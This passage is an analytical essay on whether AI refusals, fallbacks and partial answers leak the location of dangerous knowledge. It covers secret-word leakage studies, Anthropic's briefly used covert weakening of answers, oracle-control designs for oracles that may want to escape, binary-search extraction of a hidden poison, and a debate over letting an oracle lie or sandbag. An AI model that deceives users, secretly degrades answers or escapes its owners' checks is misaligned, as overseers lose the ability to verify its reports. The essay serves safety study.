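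Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models leak. The evidence is weakest for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, where the reader did slightly worse than chance at matching words to stories. Holtzman and West interpret this as a leak in reverse, since a reader who always chose the other story would do slightly better than chance. However, when DeepSeek read GPT-5.4's stories, it was right exactly half the time.

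Holtzman and West also ordered the models to avoid every theme or image that could be associated with the secret word, which protected the word itself but made the avoidance much easier to detect. Opus, for example, hid "patience" by writing about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. Across all seven models, the number of times readers named the word fell from 45 in 210 trials to two. The stories were now so far from the secret, however, that a reader choosing between two options usually chose the wrong one. With GPT-5.4 the reader was right only 9% of the time, so anyone who knew to reverse its choice would have been right 91% of the time.

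Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this worse under the stricter order by setting 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever secret each was hiding. The story hiding "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. Holtzman and West suggest that somebody who had read several of the stories could identify the secret by elimination. That is a little optimistic, because three or four other stories had no lighthouse either, but a missing lighthouse would still raise the probability of that secret from one in 15 to about one in four or five. Georgy Flyorov also had to know what normally appeared when he made the same kind of inference from the missing papers on fission.

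Short jokes didn't leak the word, because Opus told the same joke about scientists and atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets and one about a librarian for the other four. The atoms joke may still have revealed that there was a secret, since Opus told the librarian joke all 15 times when it had none. But the sample was small, and the instructions without a secret were also worded differently, which could explain the change of joke.

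Longer jokes leaked the secret about as much as stories did for some models, while five-paragraph essays clearly leaked it only for Llama. Holtzman and West attribute the leakage in stories to the many small choices a story requires about setting, characters and events, each of which the secret can influence. An oracle avoids such choices if it refuses every dangerous question with the same fixed sentence, but it makes many of them if it writes several careful paragraphs around the dangerous part of an answer.

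A decoy word reduced the leak in some models. Holtzman and West told the models to avoid the secret by concentrating on another word. With Llama, the reader then detected the real secret only 51% of the time, and the decoy 71% of the time. The decoy reduced the leak by 16 to 19 percentage points for Opus and DeepSeek, but didn't help Sonnet. In the harder guessing test, the reader named the real secret in 12 of 75 trials and the decoy in nine, but never both in the same trial.

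These secrets were single words in very short instructions, so they may have influenced the stories more than a confidential detail in a long document would. In the formal tests, only other models read the stories. An oracle's dangerous knowledge would come mostly from its training, and it is unclear whether such knowledge would affect unrelated answers the way a word in the instructions does.

### Refusals that quote the secret

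A model that writes each refusal from scratch can also make the cruder mistake of quoting the secret in the refusal itself. This happened in 27 of the 52 leaks in *Subjects, Not Authors*, a study of AI agents working with shared data. In the other 25, the model did what the questioner asked.

The agents were handling certificates of origin, trade documents that show where goods were made. The exporter's, buyer's and producer's names were confidential. The researchers gave each model the certificate with the names included and a rule against revealing them, then tried 20 tasks designed to get them out, running each task five times on nine model configurations. An earlier version of the paper reported 39 leaks, 24 of them refusals. The researchers reran the tests after discovering that some models had received stray information, such as an account's email address. The totals changed, but refusals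 still made up more than half of the leaks.

Another experiment compared this arrangement with software that removed the confidential fields before they reached the model. With only the rule to protect them, names leaked in 56 of 219 adversarial trials, though one small model accounted for 47 of the 56. With the software, none leaked. But the software removed only specified fields, so it missed the protected value in all seven test cases where that value appeared elsewhere, such as in free text.

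Removing the fields doesn't hide that something is missing, but that matters little here because everybody in the trade knows that a certificate has an exporter and a buyer. Removal also works only for secrets that arrive in a document. If an oracle works out a dangerous answer itself, the software has no field to remove.

### Finding a hazard that nobody had mentioned

These studies show that outsiders can recover both lists of forbidden topics and secrets that researchers have planted. None of them shows somebody learning of a hazard from a refusal. Holtzman and West chose the secret words themselves, and Rager and colleagues had other people's lists of censored subjects to compare with DeepSeek's.

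A real case of a refusal revealing a new danger would be hard to document. Developers mostly train models to refuse subjects that people already consider dangerous, so following up a refusal will usually lead to a danger that somebody has described before. Anyone who discovered a new poison this way would also have good reasons to keep quiet. The lack of published examples is therefore weak evidence that it can't happen.

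Researchers could test the idea without creating a real hazard by inventing a chemistry with its own rules and training a model on it. The model would refuse questions about any compound that those rules make explosive. Two groups who knew only some of the rules would then look for the explosives, but only one group would have access to the model's refusals. If that group found them much faster, the refusals would have revealed something that nobody in the group already knew.

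## Refusals, partial answers and model switches in current AI assistants

Developers of current AI assistants publish a good deal about how their assistants withhold dangerous answers. An assistant may refuse openly, leave out the harmful details, stop partway through a reply or hand the question to a weaker model. What users can infer depends on how much of this they can see.

Open refusals are still the most common response to harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 such requests to each of 16 models. In 77% of cases the model wrote a reply but didn't do what the user asked, and 90% of those replies were open refusals. In another 2% a filter blocked the exchange and the model wrote nothing. Filters blocked 9.5% of the requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20.

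### Switching to a weaker model

Anthropic describes a different method, which it calls a fallback. Its recent Claude models come with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that the classifiers flagged as cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

When Claude switches models during a conversation, the user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Programmers who use the models directly get more information. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* states that a refusal normally comes with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a sentence of explanation, though both can be blank. The programmers can decide how much of this to show their own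 users.

The classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. A fallback is therefore weaker evidence about the user's question.

Falling back to a weaker model is better for honest users than an ordinary refusal. Anthropic expects the weaker model to give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests that Fable 5 blocks. If an oracle's owners used fallbacks as cover refusals, people with harmless questions would get a somewhat worse answer instead of none. But the method only works if the weaker model can't give the dangerous answer or refuses to.

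After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. The weaker model therefore answers later questions whether or not the classifiers would have flagged them, so the user learns less about how the classifiers would have judged each one. Anthropic says it does something similar for programmers to save them from paying for attempts that would predictably fail.

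### Predicting a refusal from the question

Anthropic publishes the kinds of request that can cause a fallback. For Claude Opus 5.5 they include virology, toxicology and molecular design, so someone with a toxicology question can expect a fallback before sending it. They therefore learn almost nothing about the answer from the fallback, just as they would from a simulatable auditor's denial.

An assistant would reveal far more if it worked out each answer and withheld only the dangerous ones. A user who asked it 100 questions about mixing industrial chemicals could identify the few dangerous mixtures from its refusals, but would not learn which they were if it refused all 100 as toxicology.

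Current systems may react to both the question and the answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the classifiers look for harmful output as well as dangerous requests. When a refusal arrives before the model has written anything, the classifier had only the conversation to go on. When it arrives partway through the reply, the classifier may have reacted to the answer, although a slow check of the question would look the same from outside. If a programmer is receiving the reply as the model writes it, Anthropic marks the point where the weaker model takes over. If the classifier did react to the answer, that mark shows roughly where the flagged content began.

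The published categories also reveal something about the models' abilities. Opus 5.5 falls back to another model on biology questions, while Opus 5 doesn't, and Anthropic attributes the change to the newer model being more capable. Readers can infer that the company thinks Opus 5.5 could help somebody use biology to do harm. This does little to narrow an adversary's search, since anyone looking for a biological weapon would already have thought of virology.

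*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) measured how accurately four models predict their own refusals. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive subjects, and each came in three wordings. Accuracy ranged from 80% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A forecaster learns something new from a refusal only if it was unexpected. Claude Sonnet 4 made 63 errors in about 900 predictions of whether it would refuse. In 60 of them it predicted a refusal and then answered, and only three were refusals it hadn't predicted. GPT-5.2 had 55 unpredicted refusals, or about 6% of its predictions.

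The models were much worse at predicting their behavior when they refused some wordings of a request and answered others, with accuracy between 56% and 79%. Gondil also found almost no requests that a model refused about half the time, and concluded that models are rarely undecided. But the experiment used only three wordings of each request, so a model could refuse none, a third, two thirds or all of them, and the experiment could hardly have found a request refused about half the time.

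These results show that a model can often predict its own refusals, but this is easier for the model than for an outsider. A model that refused because it had information about a secret poison might predict the refusal perfectly and still surprise the person asking. The study's labels for how harmful each request seemed give one hint of how well people might predict refusals. Models refused only 0.3% of requests labeled "borderline" and 57% of those labeled "likely harmful", so someone who expected a refusal for every "likely harmful" request would have been wrong about 43% of them.

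### Partial answers and secretly weakened ones

In 2025 Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed "safe completions", which Li and colleagues summarize as meeting the user's underlying need without giving the harmful details. For example, someone who asks for something dangerous might get general safety advice.

Li and colleagues found that 7% of GPT-4o's refusals included substantive help of a safer kind, compared with 66% for the later GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-5.3. But 98% of GPT-5's refusals were still explicit, so the extra help seldom hid the refusal. The study counted replies with such help as refusals because they delivered none of what the user had asked for. Only about 4% of all replies delivered part of it.

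A partial answer gives the reader more to study than a fixed refusal does. If an assistant explains how to store, dilute and dispose of a chemical but not what happens when it gets hot, an attentive reader may wonder about heat. The risk of giving something away is greatest when the assistant leaves out whatever it finds dangerous in that particular answer, and smaller when it gives the same general advice about every chemical of that type.

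At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic also tried weakening some answers without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this applied to advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic and disclosed it in one paragraph of the 319-page system card, which describes the model's safety testing. The methods included modifying prompts and using steering vectors, which alter a model's internal calculations, according to the original wording reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi).

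AI researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic soon reversed the policy, so these requests now cause a visible fallback too. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can "be targeted more narrowly" and produce very few false positives (refusals of requests that the safeguard isn't meant to block). Anthropic had chosen an invisible safeguard for these reasons, but called that choice "the wrong tradeoff".

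People probing a safeguard can't easily find its limits if they don't know when they have triggered it, so its owners don't need to refuse as many harmless questions near those limits. Goldman quotes an Anthropic spokesperson warning that users might see more false positives as the company refined the visible version.

Secrecy caused other problems too. Once people had read about the practice, anyone who got a poor answer about AI development had to wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it. The suspicion spread beyond the subjects Anthropic had named. Behnam Neyshabur, a former employee, imagined Claude telling an Alzheimer's researcher that it was "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI part of the work. The lying databases have the same drawback. Anthropic's weakened answers needn't have contained anything false, but users would have taken them for the best the model could do.

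### Different rules for different people

Anthropic also lets some people ask questions that it blocks for everyone else. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model, released at the start of September. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only approved organizations in the United States can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and life sciences work.

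If the rule depends on who is asking, a refusal reveals little about the question, because people already know whether they have approval. Approved access also makes broad refusals easier to justify, because a toxicologist who needs detailed answers can apply for approval and the company doesn't have to narrow the rule for everyone else. Approved access doesn't help people who can't get approval, such as researchers outside the chosen organizations or someone with a single urgent question.

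When Fable 5 blocks a question about hacking, the user can rule out a general ignorance of hacking as the reason. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that its classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tests. It also claimed that Mythos 5, the same model without those classifiers, had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. Mythos 5 might still have failed to answer the particular question that Fable 5 blocked.

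Approved users can find out which of Fable's refusals are worth investigating by asking both versions the same question. This isn't a leak to them, because they already have permission to see the dangerous answer. But they could cause a leak by telling somebody else which refusals those are, and that would be easier to do by accident than passing on a complete set of instructions.

### What a reason gives away

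Li and colleagues also used a second AI model to sort refusals by the reason given. The refusing model appealed to ethics, harm or the law in about 70% of refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited its own rules in 6%, and claimed it couldn't do the task in 1%. The second model agreed with human judgments in 72 of 77 test cases.

Three of the older models mostly gave no reason. GPT-4o gave none in 92% of its refusals, and the two Llama 3.1 models gave none in 68% and 77% of theirs, often using much the same wording. Claude Opus 4.6, released later, gave an ethical reason 92% of the time. But Claude Opus 3, from 2024, already tended to criticize the request, so age doesn't fully explain the difference. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between companies. OpenAI's o3 gave flat refusals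 more often than the other models tested, while Claude models usually added some explanation.

Refusing with a fixed sentence protects a secret better, as the stories about secret words suggested, but users have good reasons to want an explanation. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarize a magazine article and a report on the use of AI in the Gaza war. Copilot cited "blocked content" without explaining who had blocked it or why, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarized the texts. This is one person's experience, but it shows how a bare refusal can look like censorship. Both texts were public, so a fuller explanation would have given away nothing dangerous. Explanations also help people challenge mistakes. Anthropic asks users to report blocked requests that seem unrelated to its published categories, which would be hard to do if the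 categories were secret.

A reason for refusing discloses more when it draws on the answer than when it only describes the question. "This is a toxicology question" repeats what the questioner already knew, while "Heating this mixture would release a lethal gas" gives away part of the answer. Anthropic's sample explanation for programmers describes only the question, saying that the request "could enable cyber harm". But someone about to heat the mixture by mistake needs to know about the gas, and might get hurt if the oracle gave only the category.

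The category alone can be informative when it is unexpected. If someone asks about food packaging and the refusal is marked "bio", they learn that the classifier linked their question to biology, a connection they may have missed. A named category also rules out other explanations. Anthropic's "frontier_llm" category covers help with building competing AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict, so some refusals protect its business. If every refusal looked the same, a questioner couldn't tell these business refusals from refusals about weapons.

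### Mistaken refusals as cover

Anthropic's announcements don't give a number for the false positive rate, which is needed to work out how much cover an assistant's mistaken refusals provide. The closest figure is from Fable 5's launch, when the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, including both correct and mistaken fallbacks.

Suppose that one session in 10,000 includes a question with a dangerous answer, and that the classifiers catch every such question. If 5% of sessions had a fallback, the probability that a given session with a fallback included a dangerous question would be 0.0001 / 0.05, or 0.2%. If one session in 1,000 included a dangerous question, it would be 2%. The actual figures would be somewhat higher, because fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback.

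A fallback on a biology question revealed less at launch than it does now, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model for other purposes. In August it announced a narrower classifier that had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. If the new classifier still catches every dangerous question, the same number of dangerous questions is now spread over about 15% as many fallbacks. A biology fallback is therefore about 6.7 times as likely to involve a dangerous question as before, whatever the base rate. For example, a probability of 0.2% before the change would now be about 1.3%.

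Further improvements would strengthen the signal again, as would fewer cover refusals. Users would lose fewer harmless answers, so they would be right to welcome the improvements, but someone looking for dangerous answers would benefit too.

Anthropic aims for a classifier that blocks dual-use requests, which could serve either medicine or weapons, as well as clearly harmful ones. To avoid missing dangerous requests, it also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. The margin makes refusals less revealing too, because a refused request may be harmless. Refusing harmless questions at random would hide more, because the margin's extra refusals are all close to the dangerous subject. They hide which virology questions are dangerous, but still reveal that the dangerous subject is virology.

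The calculation also overstates how much cover mistaken refusals provide, because people can recognize many of them as mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier on Claude 4 Opus blocked a request for a synthetic biology study plan. They also found that larger models refused to write ordinary code with "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust, while smaller models complied. Any Rust programmer would know that the refusal was a mistake, so it wouldn't make a refusal on another subject look more innocent. A mistaken refusal provides cover only if the question could plausibly have had a dangerous answer.

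Anthropic's billing rules also indicate which refusals are least likely to be mistakes. The company charges programmers for some refusals that arrive before any output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, it charges for these refusals only in categories where it measures few false positives, which include biology but not cybersecurity. So a refusal marked "bio" is less likely to be a mistake than one marked "cyber".

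Charging for refused requests won't stop many people from collecting refusals. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), a thousand refused requests of 400 tokens each would cost about $4. Anthropic's decision to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days may do more to stop them, because it helps the company detect attacks spread over many requests.

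More capable models may need wider safety margins. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider margin for cybersecurity because of its greater abilities. The model still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards were more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

Anthropic was able to make the August biology classifier narrower by rewriting the rules it learns from. The new rules describe harmless uses in detail and draw on advice from experts inside and outside the company. This approach works for dangers that the experts can describe in advance.

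## An oracle that alone knows which answers are dangerous

Anthropic's experts can describe the dangers of virology because virologists have studied them for decades. A superintelligent oracle might know of dangers that nobody suspects. For example, it might see that two ordinary pottery glazes give off a lethal gas when fired together in a certain way. If a potter asks about those glazes, the oracle has to reply somehow, and other people may learn from how it replies.

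Research on superintelligent oracles has mostly focused on the oracle's own motives. *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, looks for ways to control a system whose goals may be flawed. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume, as a worst case, that the oracle wants to escape and that at least one possible answer would get people to release it. One of their two designs is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its owners consider safe, such as "yes" and "no".

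Their other design is the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, its answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic system later rewards the oracle for how accurately it predicted what happened. Otherwise, the owners shut the oracle down without a reward before they read its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke don't discuss refusals, and a blank answer appears only in one of their definitions, but their designs have implications for what refusals can give away. The counterfactual oracle's silences reveal nothing about the question, because they happen at random. An untrustworthy oracle that could choose when to refuse could encode a message in its refusals, however short its list of permitted answers.

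An oracle with good motives has a different problem, because even its well-meant refusals can help somebody who wants to do harm.

### Why harmless questions have to go too

Take a group of questions that look alike to the questioner, so that nothing they know makes one more likely than another to have a dangerous answer. Let d be the chance that the oracle refuses a dangerous question in the group, and h the chance that it refuses a harmless one. Bayes' rule then gives:

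odds of danger after a refusal = odds before × d / h

odds of danger after an answer = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − h)

A refusal reveals no location only if it leaves the odds unchanged, so d must equal h. The oracle must also refuse every dangerous question to avoid releasing a dangerous answer, so d must be 1. Then h must be 1 as well, and the oracle has to refuse every question in the group.

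The oracle has to refuse every question that might, for all the questioner knows, be dangerous, even in groups that contain no hazard. If it answered freely wherever it knew of no danger, the questioner could tell the safe groups from the others. Like the strict salary auditors' rule, this policy is simulatable.

Owners who would accept some leakage could use cover refusals, where the oracle refuses some harmless questions along with the dangerous ones. It can then answer the other harmless questions, but each refusal is some evidence that the answer is dangerous.

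In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) reach a related result by another route. They model an attacker and a defender who can both read an AI's advice, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker is at least as good at calculation as the defender, and can work out his own best strategy fairly easily once he knows hers. So if the AI's advice always lets the defender find her best strategy, it always lets the attacker find his too.

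They also describe a game, this time not zero-sum, in which a helpful AI's silence harms the defender. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender scores 2. An AI that knows her strength and can prove it publicly will announce it when she is strong, so the attacker stays away and she scores 3. When she is weak, the AI says nothing, but the attacker infers from its silence that she is weak and makes a major attack, and she scores −10. With the AI, her average score falls from 2 to −3.5.

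If the AI could commit beforehand to staying silent in both cases, she would keep her 2. An oracle would have to settle its refusal policy in advance, as the US Navy did for its ships.

### Known hazards and unsuspected ones

The rule is tolerable for known hazards because people suspect danger in only a small part of what they might ask about. Almost anyone would guess that some virology questions have dangerous answers and that questions about French verbs don't. An oracle can refuse the suspect virology questions, make exceptions for approved virologists and answer nearly everything else. Its refusals give nothing away because the public could have picked out the same questions.

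Nobody can draw that boundary when the hazards are unsuspected. A questioner who believes that the oracle may know of a danger in any field can't rule out one in glazes, food packaging or baker's yeast. The chance that a given answer is dangerous may be one in a million, but under the strict rule the oracle must refuse if the chance is above zero. It could still translate a menu, since every plausible translation is harmless. But it couldn't say anything new about chemistry, though new discoveries would be the main reason to build it.

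Screening of DNA orders can fail in the same way. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with lists of known hazards. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) tested this method on hazards from biological families missing from the list, and required a guaranteed limit on the share of hazards missed. The list search then flagged 100% of the harmless orders. An unlisted toxin may look no more like the listed ones than a harmless sequence does, so a cut-off low enough to catch it flags everything. Hasan also built a better screener from three signals, including the scores of five language models. For unfamiliar families, its guarantee was only that the expected miss rate would stay below 24% to 49%, depending on the test.

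Unlike the DNA companies, the oracle knows which unfamiliar orders are dangerous, but it has to refuse as if it didn't know if its refusals are to reveal nothing.

### Five policies for a thousand questions

In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 questions have dangerous answers, all in one topic of 100. The table compares five policies for someone who knows the policy and can ask everything:

| Policy | Harmless questions refused | Dangerous answers released | False answers given | Location revealed |
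|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only the ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | All ten questions |
| Refuse their whole topic | 90 | 0 | 0 | The topic |
| Refuse everything | 990 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Refuse 10% regardless of danger | About 99 | About 9 | 0 | None by the refusals |
| Answer the ten falsely | 0 | 0 | 10 | None until somebody checks |

Under the fourth policy, a refused question has the same 1% chance of being dangerous as before, but the oracle withholds only about one of the ten dangerous answers. This policy resembles the counterfactual oracle, whose answers stay hidden at random. Random hiding suited Armstrong and O'Rourke's aim of preventing manipulation, but it does little to keep a recipe secret.

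Refusing a whole topic reveals nothing new only if the owners chose the topic without using what the oracle knows. Suppose they choose pesticides because people have always worried about pesticides. The oracle then refuses those questions whether or not the answers are dangerous, so the questioner learns nothing from the refusals.

However, the owners may choose the wrong topic. If they pick one of the ten blindly, they have a one in ten chance of covering the dangerous questions, and on average the oracle refuses 99 harmless questions and releases nine dangerous answers, the same as if it refused 10% of questions at random. If the owners' worries lead them to the right topic 80% of the time, the oracle releases two dangerous answers on average, an improvement that comes entirely from what people already knew.

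If the oracle chooses the topic instead, its refusals give the topic away. The leak can happen before anyone asks a question. If a company turns on a new oracle and a week later adds pottery glazes to its published list of restricted subjects, readers will guess that the oracle found something dangerous about them.

### What a location is worth

In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the owners are confident that any message of up to five bits, or five yes-or-no signals, is safe. They want to resolve a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits, so they consider getting five bits from each of two oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the two halves could combine into a dangerous message.

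A questioner can also combine refusals to learn more than any one of them reveals. Suppose one of 1,024 compounds is a cheap poison, and the oracle refuses any question that covers it. The questioner asks for the properties of 512 of the compounds. If the oracle refuses, the poison is in that half, and if it answers, the poison is in the other. After nine more questions, each halving the remaining compounds, the questioner knows which one is the poison.

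How much this helps the questioner depends partly on how long the search would take without the oracle. If testing one compound takes a week, finding the poison would take about ten years on average, and ten questions save nearly all of that time. If a test takes a minute, the questioner could test every compound in less than a day and hardly needs the oracle.

How dangerous a leak is also depends on what the questioner still has to do. If the poison is on sale in a hardware shop, its name is almost all they need. A new virus would be much harder to use. A genetic sequence of 30,000 letters, each one of four, could take 60,000 yes-or-no signals to spell out, so ten refusals would reveal very little of it.

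Sometimes the rest of the information is already public. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, note that research programs look for viruses that could cause pandemics and share their genomes, and that one program publicly ranks viruses by threat. Someone who could read all of this might need only a hint about which entry mattered. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. Baum, Berlips and colleagues also say that the number of people with the skills to assemble a virus from synthetic DNA has grown from dozens to many thousands since 2002, so a hint that was nearly useless then could be very useful now.

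A location leak therefore does the most harm when a hazard is hard to find and easy to use. Unsuspected hazards are presumably hard to find, since nobody has found them. The oracle may be the only source of information on whether they are easy to use.

Defenders can learn from a refusal too. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game in which a treasure lies in one of two places and two players each search one. If only the defender knows where it is, she gets three-quarters of it on average. If both players know, or neither does, each gets half on average, so a public tip doesn't help her. In the game, both players are equally quick, but in real life somebody could release a poison gas in an afternoon, while banning the ingredients might take years.

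Some leaks are too vague for either side to use. In another game from the same paper, the world is in one of four equally likely states. The AI announces the state if it is one of the first two, which helps the defender, and otherwise stays silent. Both players can infer from silence that one of the last two states holds, but neither can gain anything without knowing which. The defender's average rises from one half to three-quarters, though it would stay at one half if the AI announced every state. An oracle's refusals could be equally harmless if they only narrowed a poison down to "some compound of carbon", but refusals that distinguish one compound from another are precise enough to use.

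### Screening the questions

The owners could have people or a simpler program check each question first and send the oracle only those that look safe. The oracle would never see a refused question, so what it knows couldn't affect the refusal. A refusal would then reveal what the checkers thought, which the questioner could often have guessed. But the checkers would have no reason to stop the question about glazes, so the oracle would answer it.

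A cleverer checker might not be enough either. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no much faster filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. They built such models for the proof and acknowledge that these may behave in contrived ways, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good filter for a particular oracle, but it does mean that owners can't assume one exists.

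The owners could improve the screening by asking the oracle which questions to stop. But the refusals would then depend on the oracle's knowledge again, so they would reveal some of it.

### Vetted readers

The oracle could also answer everything, but only for a few trusted people. This hides which questions have dangerous answers only if those people also choose the questions. If members of the public send in questions and the trusted readers hold back the dangerous replies, the public sees the same refusals as before. If the readers ask in private and publish whatever seems useful and safe, outsiders can't tell whether an answer was withheld as dangerous or the question was never asked. MIRI's unpublished research had the same advantage. But everyone else has to hope that the readers ask the right questions.

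The owners also have to pick the right people. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users when they sign up, asking follow-up questions that a real defender could answer, or encrypting advice so that only the defender can read it. They warn that an attacker will pretend to be a defender if the advice is worth more than the effort of pretending. That effort can be very small. In their example, Claude Opus 5.5 wouldn't help a user plan remarks to upset a coworker, but it described such tactics to a user who claimed to be the target. An attacker could find it worthwhile to pretend for years to get a superintelligent oracle's answers.

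SecureDNA, described in Baum and colleagues' paper, is a real system with a problem close to the oracle's. It screens DNA orders against a list of hazards designed so that nobody can read it in full. The manufacturer's computer cuts each order into short pieces and scrambles them with the help of several servers, each of which holds only part of the key. The database stores the hazards in the same scrambled form and reports whether anything matches. A biologist who spots a new threat can add it without the operators learning what it is. The aim is to avoid making "emerging future threats credible" by listing them publicly.

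SecureDNA hides its list of hazards, but a denial still reveals a match. Baum and colleagues accept this because the manufacturer has to know which orders to refuse. In a trial on more than 67 million letters of DNA that customers had ordered, the system would have denied about 0.4% of the genes, all of them closely related to the hazards they matched. This accuracy is good for customers, but it also makes a denial a reliable sign of a match, since it is almost never a random mistake.

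The system can also show which parts of an order match publicly known hazards. A customer whose order was denied without any such match could reasonably suspect that it had matched an unpublished hazard. Laboratories with permission can apply for exemptions, so the people with the best reasons to order dangerous DNA can still get it.

### Limiting the number of questions

SecureDNA also makes it hard to collect denials. Its key servers process only as many pieces as DNA manufacturers could plausibly need. There are about a billion billion possible 30-letter sequences, so nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

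A limit on the number of questions works less well if the questioner has a shorter list to try. When the oracle refuses only the ten dangerous questions, someone who asks 20 of the 1,000 at random has about an 18% chance of at least one refusal, and a single refusal reveals the topic. A limit per person also fails if several people share their results.

A shared limit of five questions for everyone would be safer. From the pattern of answers and refusals alone, users couldn't reliably narrow 1,024 compounds to fewer than 32. But the public would get at most five answers from an oracle better at chemistry than any chemist in the world.

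### Not knowing, or pretending not to

An oracle could answer dangerous questions with "I don't know" to make them hard to tell apart from questions it really can't answer. This works better the more often it really doesn't know. Suppose 1% of questions are dangerous and the oracle claims ignorance on all of them. If it also lacks the answers to half of the harmless questions, an "I don't know" raises the probability that a question is dangerous from 1% to about 2%. If it lacks the answer to only one harmless question in 1,000, the probability rises to about 91%. An oracle good enough to discover unsuspected hazards is likely to be closer to the second case.

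The oracle could pretend not to know some harmless answers too, but these would be cover refusals with a lie added. Mattsson and colleagues consider a milder version, in which the AI's advice is deliberately imperfect so that neither side can work out its best strategy. They point out that users might see this as sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, and they expect competition between developers to discourage it.

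A model that is truly ignorant doesn't need to lie. Developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data, and if the model couldn't work it out from anything else, no trick would extract it. This may be the best remedy for hazards that people can name, such as the genomes of particular viruses. Users might notice the gaps but would learn little from them, since everyone already knows those viruses are dangerous.

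The developers wouldn't know what to leave out to prevent hazards they don't suspect. No textbook mentions the lethal gas from the glazes, and the oracle worked it out from ordinary chemistry. To prevent that, they might have to leave out chemistry altogether. They would again be withholding a whole topic without knowing what the oracle knows, and this would fail in the same way if the next hazard were in biology.

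Developers could ask one oracle to list the hazards and then train a second without whatever it would need to rediscover them. But anyone who tested the second oracle might notice strange gaps in its knowledge and reconstruct part of the list. The first oracle would still know everything on the list.

### Whether the oracle should lie

The lying oracle comes closest to what the owners want. It releases no recipe, it gives no refusal that could point to the danger, and a good lie gives an attacker a reason to look elsewhere. This matters most for a poison that is cheap, terrible and unsuspected, because an attacker may only need to know where to look. Any honest policy then has to refuse nearly everything, release some dangerous answers or give a patient questioner a lead.

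Many people think it is right to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. The oracle can't tell which of its questioners are murderers, but it could choose lies that do the others little harm. For example, it could tell the potter that firing those two glazes together will crack the pot, and the potter would stay safe and have to give up only a color scheme. The owners could even announce that about one answer in a hundred is false, much as the Census Bureau announced that it added noise. The oracle would still be more reliable than most experts.

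But some people need the truth about the gas, such as a doctor treating a potter who fired the glazes anyway, or an inspector deciding whether the glazes should be on sale. Announcing the policy would also make people doubt the true answers, as with the lying databases.

Lies can also be discovered. If the oracle falsely says that firing the glazes together will crack the pot, someone will eventually try it and see that the pot doesn't crack. If the oracle makes an honest mistake on only one harmless question in 1,000, a wrong answer is as revealing as a false "I don't know" from an oracle that knows almost everything. The oracle might also have to tell supporting lies about related chemistry, just as the databases had to lie early to avoid trouble later.

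The most serious objection is that nobody could check the oracle's reasons. It alone knows which ten questions are dangerous, so its owners couldn't distinguish a lie that protected people from one that served the oracle's own purposes. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle has a reason to be honest because an automatic system rewards it for accuracy. A lying oracle would need an exemption from that system, and it would decide when the exemption applied. The owners could ask a few trusted people to review its lies, but those people would have to either take the oracle's word for which answers were dangerous or repeat its work.

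If the owners had another way to be sure of the oracle's motives, lying might be justified for the rare hazard that anyone could use once they knew where to look. Otherwise, letting the oracle lie would take away one of the few things they can test: whether its answers are true.
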